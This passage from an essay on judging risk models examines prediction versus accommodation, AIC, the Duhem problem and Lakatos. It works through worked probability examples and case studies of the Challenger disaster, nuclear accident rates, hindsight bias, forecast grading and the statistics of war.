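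John Worrall developed this idea by separating a theory's core idea from the numbers that scientists set using data. If geologists use past landslides to set the flexible theory's threshold at 200 mm, those landslides support the figure only if there is independent reason to think that a threshold exists, and they do little to support the core idea. But if the same theory, with the threshold already set, correctly implies which slopes failed in a storm in 1950, that storm supports the core idea as well, even though it happened long before anyone had the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that the order in which theory and evidence appear affects how strongly the evidence confirms the theory.

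Mayo thinks that even evidence used to build a hypothesis can sometimes test it well. Her criterion is that the test be severe, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed it if the hypothesis were false. To show that this differs from Worrall's criterion, she gives the example of a teacher who averages a class's exam scores and then hypothesizes that the class average is that number. The hypothesis comes entirely from the scores, but they still test it as severely as possible, because a wrong average would not match them.

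Other uses of old evidence fail her criterion. A study that Leslie Kish described in 1959 compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. Testing so many relationships, like testing the sixty-odd proposed causes of the 2008 crisis, is likely to produce some significant results by chance, so a hypothesis picked from those results has not passed a severe test.

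Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo had changed her definition between the two examples. In the class-average example she asks whether the particular hypothesis would have failed if it were false, but in the infant-care example she asks whether the whole search would have produced a false success. Mayo replied that these are two versions of one idea. For someone checking a risk theory, the second question is usually more useful, because authors have often tried many theories before publishing one. Severity is then also hard to judge, since they may not say how many they discarded.

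### How much fit is an extra parameter worth?

One common safeguard against overfitting is a score that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters in a model and L is the probability that the model gives to the recorded data once the parameters have their best-fitting values. Lower scores are better.

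Suppose a geologist models the number of landslides in the district each year. Her simple model has two parameters, a base rate and an effect of rainfall, and its log-likelihood (ln L) is −20. Her elaborate model adds the effects of logging, road cuttings, snowmelt and small earthquakes. It has six parameters and a log-likelihood of −18.

| Model | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | −20 | 4 + 40 = 44 |
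| Elaborate | 6 | −18 | 12 + 36 = 48 |

The elaborate model fits better, since it makes the recorded data about 7.4 times as probable (the exponential of 2) as the simple model does. But the simple model has the better AIC score. To score better, the elaborate model's four extra parameters would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 4, which means making the data at least 55 times as probable.

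The penalty is this size because when scientists fit a parameter to data, they also fit some of the noise. In a large sample, this raises the log-likelihood of the old data by about half a unit too much for each parameter, and the resulting error in the estimate lowers the log-likelihood of new data of the same size by about another half unit. The log-likelihood of the old data therefore overstates how well the model will fit new data by about one unit per parameter. Subtracting k, the number of parameters, corrects for this, and AIC is the corrected figure multiplied by −2.

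Sober (2002) sets out the assumptions behind Akaike's proof in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*. The new data must come from the same underlying process as the old, and the forecast's inputs, such as rainfall, must vary in the same way as before. Repeated estimates of each parameter should roughly follow a normal curve. The proof also uses a particular measure of the distance between a model and the truth. In small samples, AIC tends to favour models with too many parameters.

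The first assumption is the most likely to fail in work on risk. If a company clears the forest after the geologist's record ends, landslides no longer come from the same process, and the effect of logging may become the most important term in the model. AIC cannot detect this change because it uses only the old data. It also counts only the parameters in the models she compares, so if she tried fifty possible causes and kept the four that fitted best, a penalty for four parameters is far too small.

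The AIC score also estimates how well a model will forecast, which, as Shmueli showed, is different from how likely it is to be true. Sober points out that scientists often test models they already know to be false, such as one that gives two large populations of corn plants exactly the same average height. He infers that they want predictive accuracy rather than truth. A good AIC score is therefore a reason to use the simple landslide model next year, but not a reason to believe that logging is harmless.

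### What does a missed forecast refute?

A theory can produce a forecast only when combined with other assumptions. Oreskes and colleagues made this point about models of nature, but the classic statement is by the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He argued that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, and that if the prediction is wrong, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Philosophers call this the Duhem problem. It is one reason a weaker form of the seismic gap theory survived after the gap forecasts were rejected.

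The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two planets to illustrate the problem. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations of where an eighth should be led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same repair for Mercury by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist, and Newton's theory was at fault. Before anyone looked for the proposed planets, the two repairs were equally reasonable.

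The landslide theory can have the same problem. Its core claim is that slopes fail when the water pressure in the soil passes a critical level. To make a forecast, the geologist must also assume that the rain gauge in the valley shows how much rain falls on the slopes, and that soil drains as slowly on the slopes as in her laboratory. She forecasts that if more than 200 mm of rain falls in ten days, there is a 95% chance that at least one of ten slopes above a village will slide. In the next wet season, 260 mm falls in ten days, and all ten slopes hold.

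How much the failed prediction counts against the theory depends on how well supported each part was beforehand. Suppose the geologist was 80% confident in the theory and 60% in the drainage assumption, thought the two were independent, and did not doubt the rain gauge. If either was false, she gave the slopes a 70% chance of holding. A colleague agreed with her on everything else, but was 40% confident in the theory and 90% in the drainage assumption.

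| | Theory, before | Theory, after | Drainage assumption, before | Drainage assumption, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geologist | 80% | 64% | 60% | 28% |
| Colleague | 40% | 10% | 90% | 85% |

After the same missed forecast, she suspects the drainage assumption, while he nearly gives up the theory. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The miss should reduce their confidence in the theory, but it cannot settle their argument.

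### Honest repair and evasion

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists were often right to protect a theory after a failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he judged a series of theories instead of a single one. The theories in a series share a hard core, which scientists keep, surrounded by a protective belt of side assumptions, which they change when a forecast fails. He called a series progressive if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival theories did not, and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or keep getting their new predictions wrong.

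His favourite example of degeneration was Marxism. It had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. He said that when these predictions failed, Marxists explained each failure but never successfully predicted anything surprising.

The geologist could try to save her theory by saying that the ten slopes must have been unusually strong that year. This fits the result but implies nothing else that anyone could check, so Lakatos would regard it as an evasion. She could also raise the threshold to 300 mm. The new threshold is testable, but it only withdraws her earlier forecast for storms of between 200 and 300 mm. If she raises the threshold again after every miss, her theory is degenerating.

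A better repair is to propose that the rock under the ten slopes is fractured and lets the water out. If so, pressure gauges in the soil there will show low readings during the next storm, and elsewhere in the district slopes on fractured rock will hold while slopes on clay slide. Suppose the geologist names twelve other slopes in advance, six of each kind, and four of them slide in the next big storm, all on clay. If the rock made no difference and every slope were equally likely to slide, the chance that all four would be on clay is only 3%. The repair has therefore passed a fairly severe test in Mayo's sense as well. If the gauges had shown that the pressure passed the critical level while the slopes held, the geologist could no longer use drainage to explain why they held, and the result would count strongly against the core of her theory.

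Lakatos's rule can be too strict about repairs that rest on evidence already in hand. During the solar eclipse of 1919, British astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight, which Einstein's theory predicted to be 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of results supported the theory and a third did not. The astronomers discarded the third set after concluding that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends this decision, arguing that the evidence of damage had severely tested the claim that the third set was unreliable. Robert Hudson disagrees, arguing that there were good historical reasons to question that claim. An old survey showing fractured rock under the ten slopes would likewise justify the geologist's repair before any new storm.

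The rule also has no time limit. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating series can recover, so a defender can always ask for more time. This may not matter much in astronomy, but a village has to decide whether to build below the slopes. It can reasonably stop relying on a degenerating theory, even if researchers have good reasons to keep working on it.

### What an explanation adds

Lipton thought explanations deserved credit for more than the predictions they lead to. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he argued that scientists often infer that a hypothesis is true because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. By "best" he meant the explanation that would provide the most understanding, for example by giving a precise mechanism or by connecting facts that had seemed unrelated. (These qualities overlap with Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories.)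 He claimed that scientists use how much understanding an explanation would provide as a guide to how probable it is. If "best" simply meant "most probable", the rule wouldn't help them judge which explanation that was.

One of his main examples is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician who in the 1840s wanted to know why childbed fever killed many more women in one maternity ward of a Vienna hospital than in the other. Overcrowding could not explain the difference, because the safer ward was more crowded. Medical students who had come from dissecting corpses examined women in the dangerous ward, while midwives worked in the other. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying something from the corpses on their hands. He made them disinfect their hands, and deaths in the ward fell sharply.

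A statistical model could have forecast the deaths in each ward quite accurately from the previous year's figures, but it would not have shown Semmelweis what to change. An explanation can do that, and can also show when such a forecast will stop working, for instance if the students and midwives exchange wards. This is valuable even if the explanation doesn't make next year's forecast more accurate, but it depends on the explanation being at least partly true. The fall in deaths was much better evidence of that than the explanation's fit with the earlier facts.

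Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Scientists can compare only the explanations that someone has thought of, and the true one may not be among them. Suppose investigators of a factory explosion have four explanations and would be 80% confident in the best one if they knew that the true one was among the four. If there is only a 50% chance that it is, the best explanation has a probability of 40%. Mill made a similar point in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that two conflicting hypotheses may account for all the known facts, and that there are probably a thousand more that human minds are unable to conceive.

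Lipton replied that scientists use background theories to judge which explanation is best, and that they could not rank explanations reliably unless many of those theories were close to the truth. He argued that since scientists chose the background theories in the same way, they must have been considering some good candidates. This defence is reasonable in a mature science such as chemistry, but much weaker for theories of war or financial crisis, where the background theories are in dispute.

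The Semmelweis case gives some support to both philosophers. He blamed decaying matter from the corpses because germ theory was not yet established and bacteria were not among the explanations he compared. He correctly predicted that disinfecting the students' hands would save lives, though he was wrong about what was on them.

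## What can a disaster show about the model that missed it?

When a disaster happens that was very unlikely according to a risk model, several explanations usually fit, and as van Fraassen warned, nobody may have thought of the right one. Suppose an engineer estimates that water will come over a town's flood wall once in 1,000 years, but it happens within ten. She may have used wrong inputs, such as an erroneous rainfall record. Her model may have the wrong structure, for instance by treating two rivers as independent when the same storms feed both. She may have omitted a cause, such as the collapse of a dam upstream. Or the estimate may have been sound and the town misused it, for example by letting the wall crumble when she had assumed it would be kept in good repair.

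The flood may also have been bad luck. If the estimate was right, the chance of a flood within ten years was about 1%. If a fault in the model hid a true rate of one in 50 years, the chance was 18%. The flood is therefore evidence of a fault, since it was about 18 times as likely with one that size as without. But it doesn't show which fault, because any of them could have hidden a rate that high. Faults can also combine, as when banks in 2007–09 relied on old market data and on a method that was slow to absorb new data.

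### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

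NASA lost Challenger on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight. Columbia broke up in 2003, and when the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

| Chance of loss per flight | At least one loss in 25 flights | At least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% | 0.00009% |

The first 25 flights favoured the engineers' figure over the managers' by nearly 800 to 1. Someone who thought before the flights that the managers were a hundred times more likely to be right should have been 89% confident in the engineers' figure afterwards. A single disaster rarely provides such strong evidence, but this one did because the managers' claim was so extreme. Over all 135 flights, the ratio is about 260,000 to 1.

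The record shows much less about how large the risk was. If every flight had the same chance of loss, two losses in 135 flights would be compatible with a chance of anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19 (a 95% confidence interval). The chance also changed over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses thirty years of flight experience to reconstruct the risk at important points in the programme. The reconstructed risk for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

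Hamlin found that the risk of losing a shuttle hardly fell over the first 25 flights. If it stayed at 1 in 12 per flight, NASA had only a 12% chance of completing the first 24 without a loss, so NASA had been lucky. But Hamlin's reconstruction of the risk relies on knowledge of both accidents, and the first 25 flights alone can't confirm it. Their outcomes are only 1.3 times as likely if the risk was 1 in 12 as if it was 1 in 100.

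Feynman's account and later studies contain examples of all four faults. The managers' figure was a bad input to any decision about launching. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". But the need for a crewed vehicle to be safe is not evidence that the Shuttle was.

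One model also had a weak structure. Hot gas had eroded some O-rings on earlier flights, and NASA predicted the depth of erosion from a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the curve's value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Feynman objected only to believing the curve's predictions, not to fitting it.

Officials also misused a sound experiment, which had shown that an O-ring failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. Erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of that depth, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

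A subtler misuse, common with new rockets, is to apply a risk estimate for a mature vehicle to its early flights. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, point out that risk assessments usually describe a vehicle after testing and flight experience have removed many early faults. An estimate that is right for the hundredth flight may therefore be far too low for the first.

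Omitted or underrated causes probably accounted for most of the early risk. Benjamin and his co-authors recalculated that risk as if neither accident had happened. To do this, they lowered the probabilities of a booster failure and of damage from debris, which had destroyed Columbia. They concluded that the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time.

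The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, said in an interview reproduced by collectSPACE that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. This is plausible for the exact figure, but the safety officer's count was available before the accident and was enough to show that 1 in 100,000 was not credible. At least one early forecast, 1 in 35, was also much closer to the reconstructed risk. That is weaker evidence against Shannon's claim, because it is easy to pick out the best forecast afterwards.

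### Counting nuclear accidents

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami left the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan without power, and the cores of three reactors melted. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a core melt by probabilistic safety assessment. They trace the sequences of failures that could cause one, multiply the probabilities along each sequence, and add the results. The first large assessment, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

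How far experience departs from this depends on which events count. Benjamin and his co-authors count three accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, list ten, adding partial meltdowns and accidents at early experimental reactors and treating Fukushima as one event. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, counts Fukushima as three events but omits an accident at a research reactor in Idaho, for a total of eleven.

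| Who counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the 1975 prediction was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 | 6 in a billion |
| Lévêque | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | under 1 in a billion |

(The last column assumes a constant rate and independent accidents, so it exaggerates the case against the prediction in the bottom row, where three melts had the same cause.)

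The prediction looks doubtful if three accidents are counted and hopeless if ten are. But the longer list includes experimental designs from the 1950s and 1960s, while the 1975 study was about American commercial reactors. Strictly, Chernobyl and Fukushima do not test it either, since neither was in the United States. They are relevant to whether such assessments can be trusted in general, but in that case the testers should have decided beforehand which reactors to include.

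Benjamin and colleagues also divide the accidents by cause. They argue that only Fukushima came from a risk the study had recognised. The study had not allowed for the poor instruments that made Three Mile Island worse, and the operators' errors at Chernobyl were of a kind that assessments did not cover. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. This division is useful because it suggests that the study went wrong mainly by leaving causes out. The predicted total was still too low, because people who live near a reactor are exposed to the omitted causes as well. Benjamin and colleagues accept this, and conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the predicted one.

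Even people who agree on the events can disagree about what Fukushima changed. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque applied four statistical models to the same ten accidents.

| Model | Core melt rate before Fukushima | Rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 1.08 times |
| Constant rate, combined with a 1990 safety assessment | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 1.08 times |
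| Steady improvement over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 44 times |

They prefer the last model because it gives old accidents less weight as reactors change. (Their abstract describes the increase as tenfold, but their estimates imply a factor of 44.) With the 433 reactors then in operation, a rate of 1 in 510 would mean a 57% chance of another core melt somewhere within a year. A model whose estimate changes this much after one event is very sensitive to when accidents happen, and ten accidents provide little evidence of how quickly old ones lose relevance. The constant-rate models have the opposite weakness, since they treat a 1960 reactor and a 2010 reactor as equally dangerous.

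In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents by cost, including those at mines, fuel factories and other sites that serve the nuclear industry. Accidents costing at least $20 million now happen at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. This broader definition gives them far more data, but most of these accidents are not core melts, so the rate can't be compared directly with a safety assessment. To estimate the chance of another Fukushima, they have to extrapolate from the sizes of smaller accidents. They estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and warn that the uncertainty is tremendous.

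Whether nuclear power seems to have become more dangerous also depends on whether incidents are counted per year or per reactor. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports an average of 0.55 incidents a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 since. But the number of reactors grew sharply until 1990, and the rate per reactor fell in Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's data.

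These disagreements lead to very different estimates of risk. In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) calculate that in a world with 400 reactors, a major accident would be expected every 25 years based on past events, but every 2,500 years based on safety assessments.

### Reasons for discounting an accident

Specialists have given several reasons why past accidents should not count against the assessments. One is bad luck, and a version of this defence is that the observed rate falls within the uncertainty that experts had stated. Lévêque cites a 1990 assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia, which put the upper limit at 1.3 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years. That is one in about 7,700 reactor-years, so the observed rate of one in 1,300 is well above the limit. Lévêque mistakenly converts the limit to one in 769, which would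 make the observed rate unremarkable.

Another reason is limited scope. Wheatley and colleagues report that some specialists consider the method sound but say many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. If they are right, officials and the public have misused the assessments by treating a partial estimate as the whole risk.

Some experts also argue that we can learn little about today's reactors from old accidents, because every reactor is unique or because the industry fixes each weakness an accident reveals. After Three Mile Island, for example, American plants got control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers' clients also learn from their losses, yet insurers still find stable patterns. And if reactors are too different for an accident at one to be evidence about another, then years of safe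 operation at other plants are not evidence either.

The sociologist John Downer criticised this kind of reasoning in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014). He described four defences that experts use after an accident. They say that the assessment did not really fail, that the failed assessment was unlike the others, that people broke the rules it depended on, or that engineers have since corrected the flaw. He worries that together these defences can protect confidence in the calculations after almost any accident.

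Downer is right that the defences are too easy to combine, but any one of them may be true, and some can be tested. If the industry learns from accidents, the accident rate should fall. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, the rate fell from the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl, but has been roughly stable since. The median cost of an accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the largest accidents came to dominate the total cost. The industry therefore seems to have learned, but incompletely. Anyone who drops an old accident from the count because engineers have fixed its cause should also allow for causes that nobody has found yet.

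At Fukushima, the evidence suggests that the model used wrong inputs and left out a combination of events. According to Lévêque, the official estimate put the yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at less than 1 in 50,000. Historical research has found six such earthquakes on that coast since 869, or about one every 190 years. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, the flood disabled its backup generators, and the plant had no electricity supply for 11 days. Safety assessments generally assumed that power would return within 24 hours.

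### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

After an accident like Fukushima, the warnings look obvious. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how much knowing an outcome changes how likely it seems to have been. He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. People told that a different outcome had happened rated that one as more likely instead. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

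Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found that memory changes in a similar way. Before Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Later they asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

An investigator should therefore rely on dated documents more than on memory, and ask what people could have known at each stage. When Fukushima's six-metre sea wall was built in 1966, the earthquake of 869 was known to have produced a four-metre wave nearby. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque say that evidence of waves above ten metres emerged in the 1980s, and that the operator ignored it. On that evidence, the failure to raise the wall later is easier to criticise than the wall's original height.

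### Why grading only the disasters rewards alarmists

Investigators who look only at disasters can go wrong even if their memories are perfect. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers praised the few economists who had predicted it, but seldom asked how often those economists had predicted crises that never came. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) by simulating 10,000 outcomes.

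Each outcome was the sum of a signal, which forecasters could see, and noise, which nobody could predict. Both had a mean of zero, and their variances were 1/3 for the signal and 2/3 for the noise. If the outcome were a river's level, the signal would be rain that has already fallen and the noise would be rain still to come. The best possible forecast is the signal. An "extremist" always added 2.5 to it, which is a huge exaggeration when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

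| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The signal (best possible) | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero (the average) | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| The signal plus 2.5 (extremist) | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error is about ten times that of the best forecast. But over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error is smaller. The average outcome in this group is about 2.1, and most of that is noise, because an outcome is unlikely to be so large unless the noise was high. The signal averages about 0.7, so the best forecast is too low by 1.4 on average, while the extremist's is too high by 1.1.

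Someone who grades forecasters only after floods will therefore prefer the one who always predicts a flood. The remedy Lerch and colleagues recommend for anyone who divides up the record is to group the cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. On all the days when the extremist forecast a level of 3, the average level would be 0.5, and the exaggeration would be plain. (Statisticians have also designed scores that emphasise extreme events without rewarding alarmists.)

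Treating a disaster as proof that a risk assessment was poor can have legal consequences. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were finally cleared in 2015. The earthquake alone could not show that they had assessed the risk poorly, whatever they should have told the public.

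### Warning signs found only in systems that collapsed

Selection can also lead researchers to false theories about causes. Some ecologists think that as a lake or fish population approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and each measurement becomes more similar to the one before. Researchers have often looked for these warning signs in the records of systems known to have collapsed.

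Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, tested this approach on simulated animal populations that were not approaching a tipping point. Conditions stayed constant, but a population that fell below a critical size by chance would die out, and 266 did. Many of these showed a stronger rising trend in the warning signs just beforehand than identical populations that survived.

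A stable population keeps returning towards its normal size, so to die out by chance it has to suffer a rapid run of losses. Such a run makes the fluctuations look larger and successive measurements more alike. The bad luck therefore produced the warning signs. That they preceded a collapse doesn't show that they worked, because, as Boettiger and Hastings point out, such a population would still probably have recovered at the moment of the warning.

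Boettiger and Hastings compare the error to the prosecutor's fallacy. In a Californian trial, a mathematician testified that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the culprit's description, and the prosecution treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But several innocent people might match in a large enough population, just as some stable systems will collapse by chance in a long enough history. A method that compared each population with a specific model of an approaching tipping point gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim it is immune to the bias. They prefer experiments on many similar systems, in which researchers observe those that survive as well as those that collapse.

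### How to run a fair inquiry

Investigators can rarely repeat a real disaster, but they can also study similar cases where no disaster happened. In the flood wall example, they would first find the engineer's original estimate, along with its date, assumptions and intended use. They would then list every wall that had received a similar rating, setting the rule for inclusion without regard to which walls flooded.

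Suppose there are 100 such walls, each rated at one flood in 1,000 years. Over ten years the chance that at least one floods is 63%, so a single flood is no reason to suspect the ratings, even though it had only a 1% chance at that particular wall. If four flood, the chance of bad luck falls to about 2%. (This assumes that the floods are independent. If one storm caused all four, they are closer to a single event.)

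To tell these faults apart, the investigators can put the actual rainfall into the model, as a tester could have put actual house prices into the mortgage stress test. If the model then predicts the flood, the rainfall estimates were wrong. If it doesn't, they should look for a missing cause, a faulty equation, or a wall in worse condition than the model assumed. To limit hindsight bias, they can give outside engineers the files on several walls and ask them to judge the original work without knowing which ones flooded. This is impossible for a disaster as famous as Fukushima, but feasible for most accidents.

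Investigators should also look for each supposed warning sign at the walls that held. If three of the four walls that failed had cracks, but so did half of the 96 that held, cracks may not have been the cause. Even if cracks made no difference, three or more of the four would be cracked about a third of the time.

Leaving out uneventful cases can hide a real cause as easily as it can suggest a false one. Challenger's last launch took place in colder weather than any previous flight, and engineers worried beforehand that the cold would stiffen the O-rings. The discussion centred on earlier flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage, whose records NASA already had before the launch. The rings were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three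 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

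## How much can be learned when the event almost never happens?

NASA had enough damaged O-rings to compare cold launches with warm ones. For many of the gravest risks there is little to compare, because the harm has happened once or never. Suppose two theories disagree about a chemical plant. One gives it a 1% chance of a major gas leak each year, and the other gives 0.1%. A year without a leak has a probability of 99% under the first theory and 99.9% under the second, so it favours the lower figure by about 1.009 to 1. If years are independent, n quiet years favour it by

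(0.999/0.99)^n

Suppose one theory puts the yearly chance of a leak at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Each year without a leak favors the lower figure by a factor of 0.999/0.99, so it would take ln(10)/ln(0.999/0.99), or about 254, leak-free years to favor it by a factor of 10. Even if the lower figure is right, there is a 22% chance of a leak before then. A single leak is ten times as likely under the higher figure, so it would cancel all 254 years of evidence.

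When two theories give different small yearly chances of a leak, the number of leak-free years needed to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1 is roughly 2.3 divided by the difference between the chances. If both chances fall tenfold, the wait grows tenfold, but a single leak still favours the higher figure by 10 to 1 because it is still ten times the lower one.

| Yearly chance under the two theories | Quiet years needed to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1 |
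|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 24 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 254 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 2,560 |
| 0.01% and 0.001% | 25,600 |

A record with no disasters can discredit a theory that predicts frequent disasters within a working lifetime, but it is little help in choosing between theories that predict disasters are rare.

A tester with no rival theories to compare can still put an upper limit on the risk. If each trial has a probability p of disaster, the chance of none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown the Shuttle 24 times without a loss, which put the upper limit at about 12%. That was too high to rule out even the reconstructed risk of 1 in 12. To lower the limit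 to 0.1%, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss.

### Why scores barely punish the mistake

If a forecaster states a probability q for an event whose true probability is p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecast doesn't affect the first term, so an error adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty. Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.009², or 0.000081 per question. Forecasting a 50.9% chance that a fair coin will land heads adds exactly as much, although that error is trivial and the 0.1% forecast understates a danger tenfold.

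The logarithmic score is more sensitive. The expected cost of the error is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which comes to 0.0141 for the same mistake. That adds 25% to the loss an honest forecaster would expect, compared with 0.8% under the Brier score. The logarithmic score also treats understatement as worse than exaggeration. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% costs 0.0067, about half as much, whereas the Brier cost is the same in both directions.

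But even a more sensitive score can't make up for a lack of events. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. In that case, a forecaster who always said 0.1% beats one who correctly said 1% on both scores.

### Has major war declined?

Rare events are even harder to learn from when their sizes vary enormously. If the distribution of sizes has a heavy tail, one or two huge events may be the only difference between a violent period and a long calm. This problem is central to a dispute about war.

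In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence had declined. His case about war rested mainly on the "long peace" after 1945 and the further decline after the Cold War, as Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel explain in *After the Hemoclysm*. Pinker knew that war sizes have a heavy tail, and wrote that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely but not astronomically so. His critics replied that, with such a tail, the long peace might just be luck.

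Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts from the last 2,000 years. Those that killed more than 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, so they thought sixty years without one was weak evidence that such conflicts had become rarer. If these conflicts happen at random at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is 52%. If the rate had halved, the chance would be 72%, so sixty years without one favours a halved rate over an unchanged rate by only 1.4 to 1.

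They also argued that the average death toll of past conflicts understates the danger, because the record is too short to include the rarest and largest conflicts. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people (scaled to today's population), they estimated that the true average is about twice the recorded one. But this estimate extends a fitted curve to a war that kills everyone, and no conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the world's population.

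Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, used a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to estimate how long the peace would have to last before it could be distinguished from chance. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the fitted probability of more than x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as large are about 30% as common. Very different histories could arise even if this curve never changed. In 50 wars drawn from it, there is a 25% chance that the largest has fewer than about 6 million battle deaths and a 25% chance that it has more than about 120 million.

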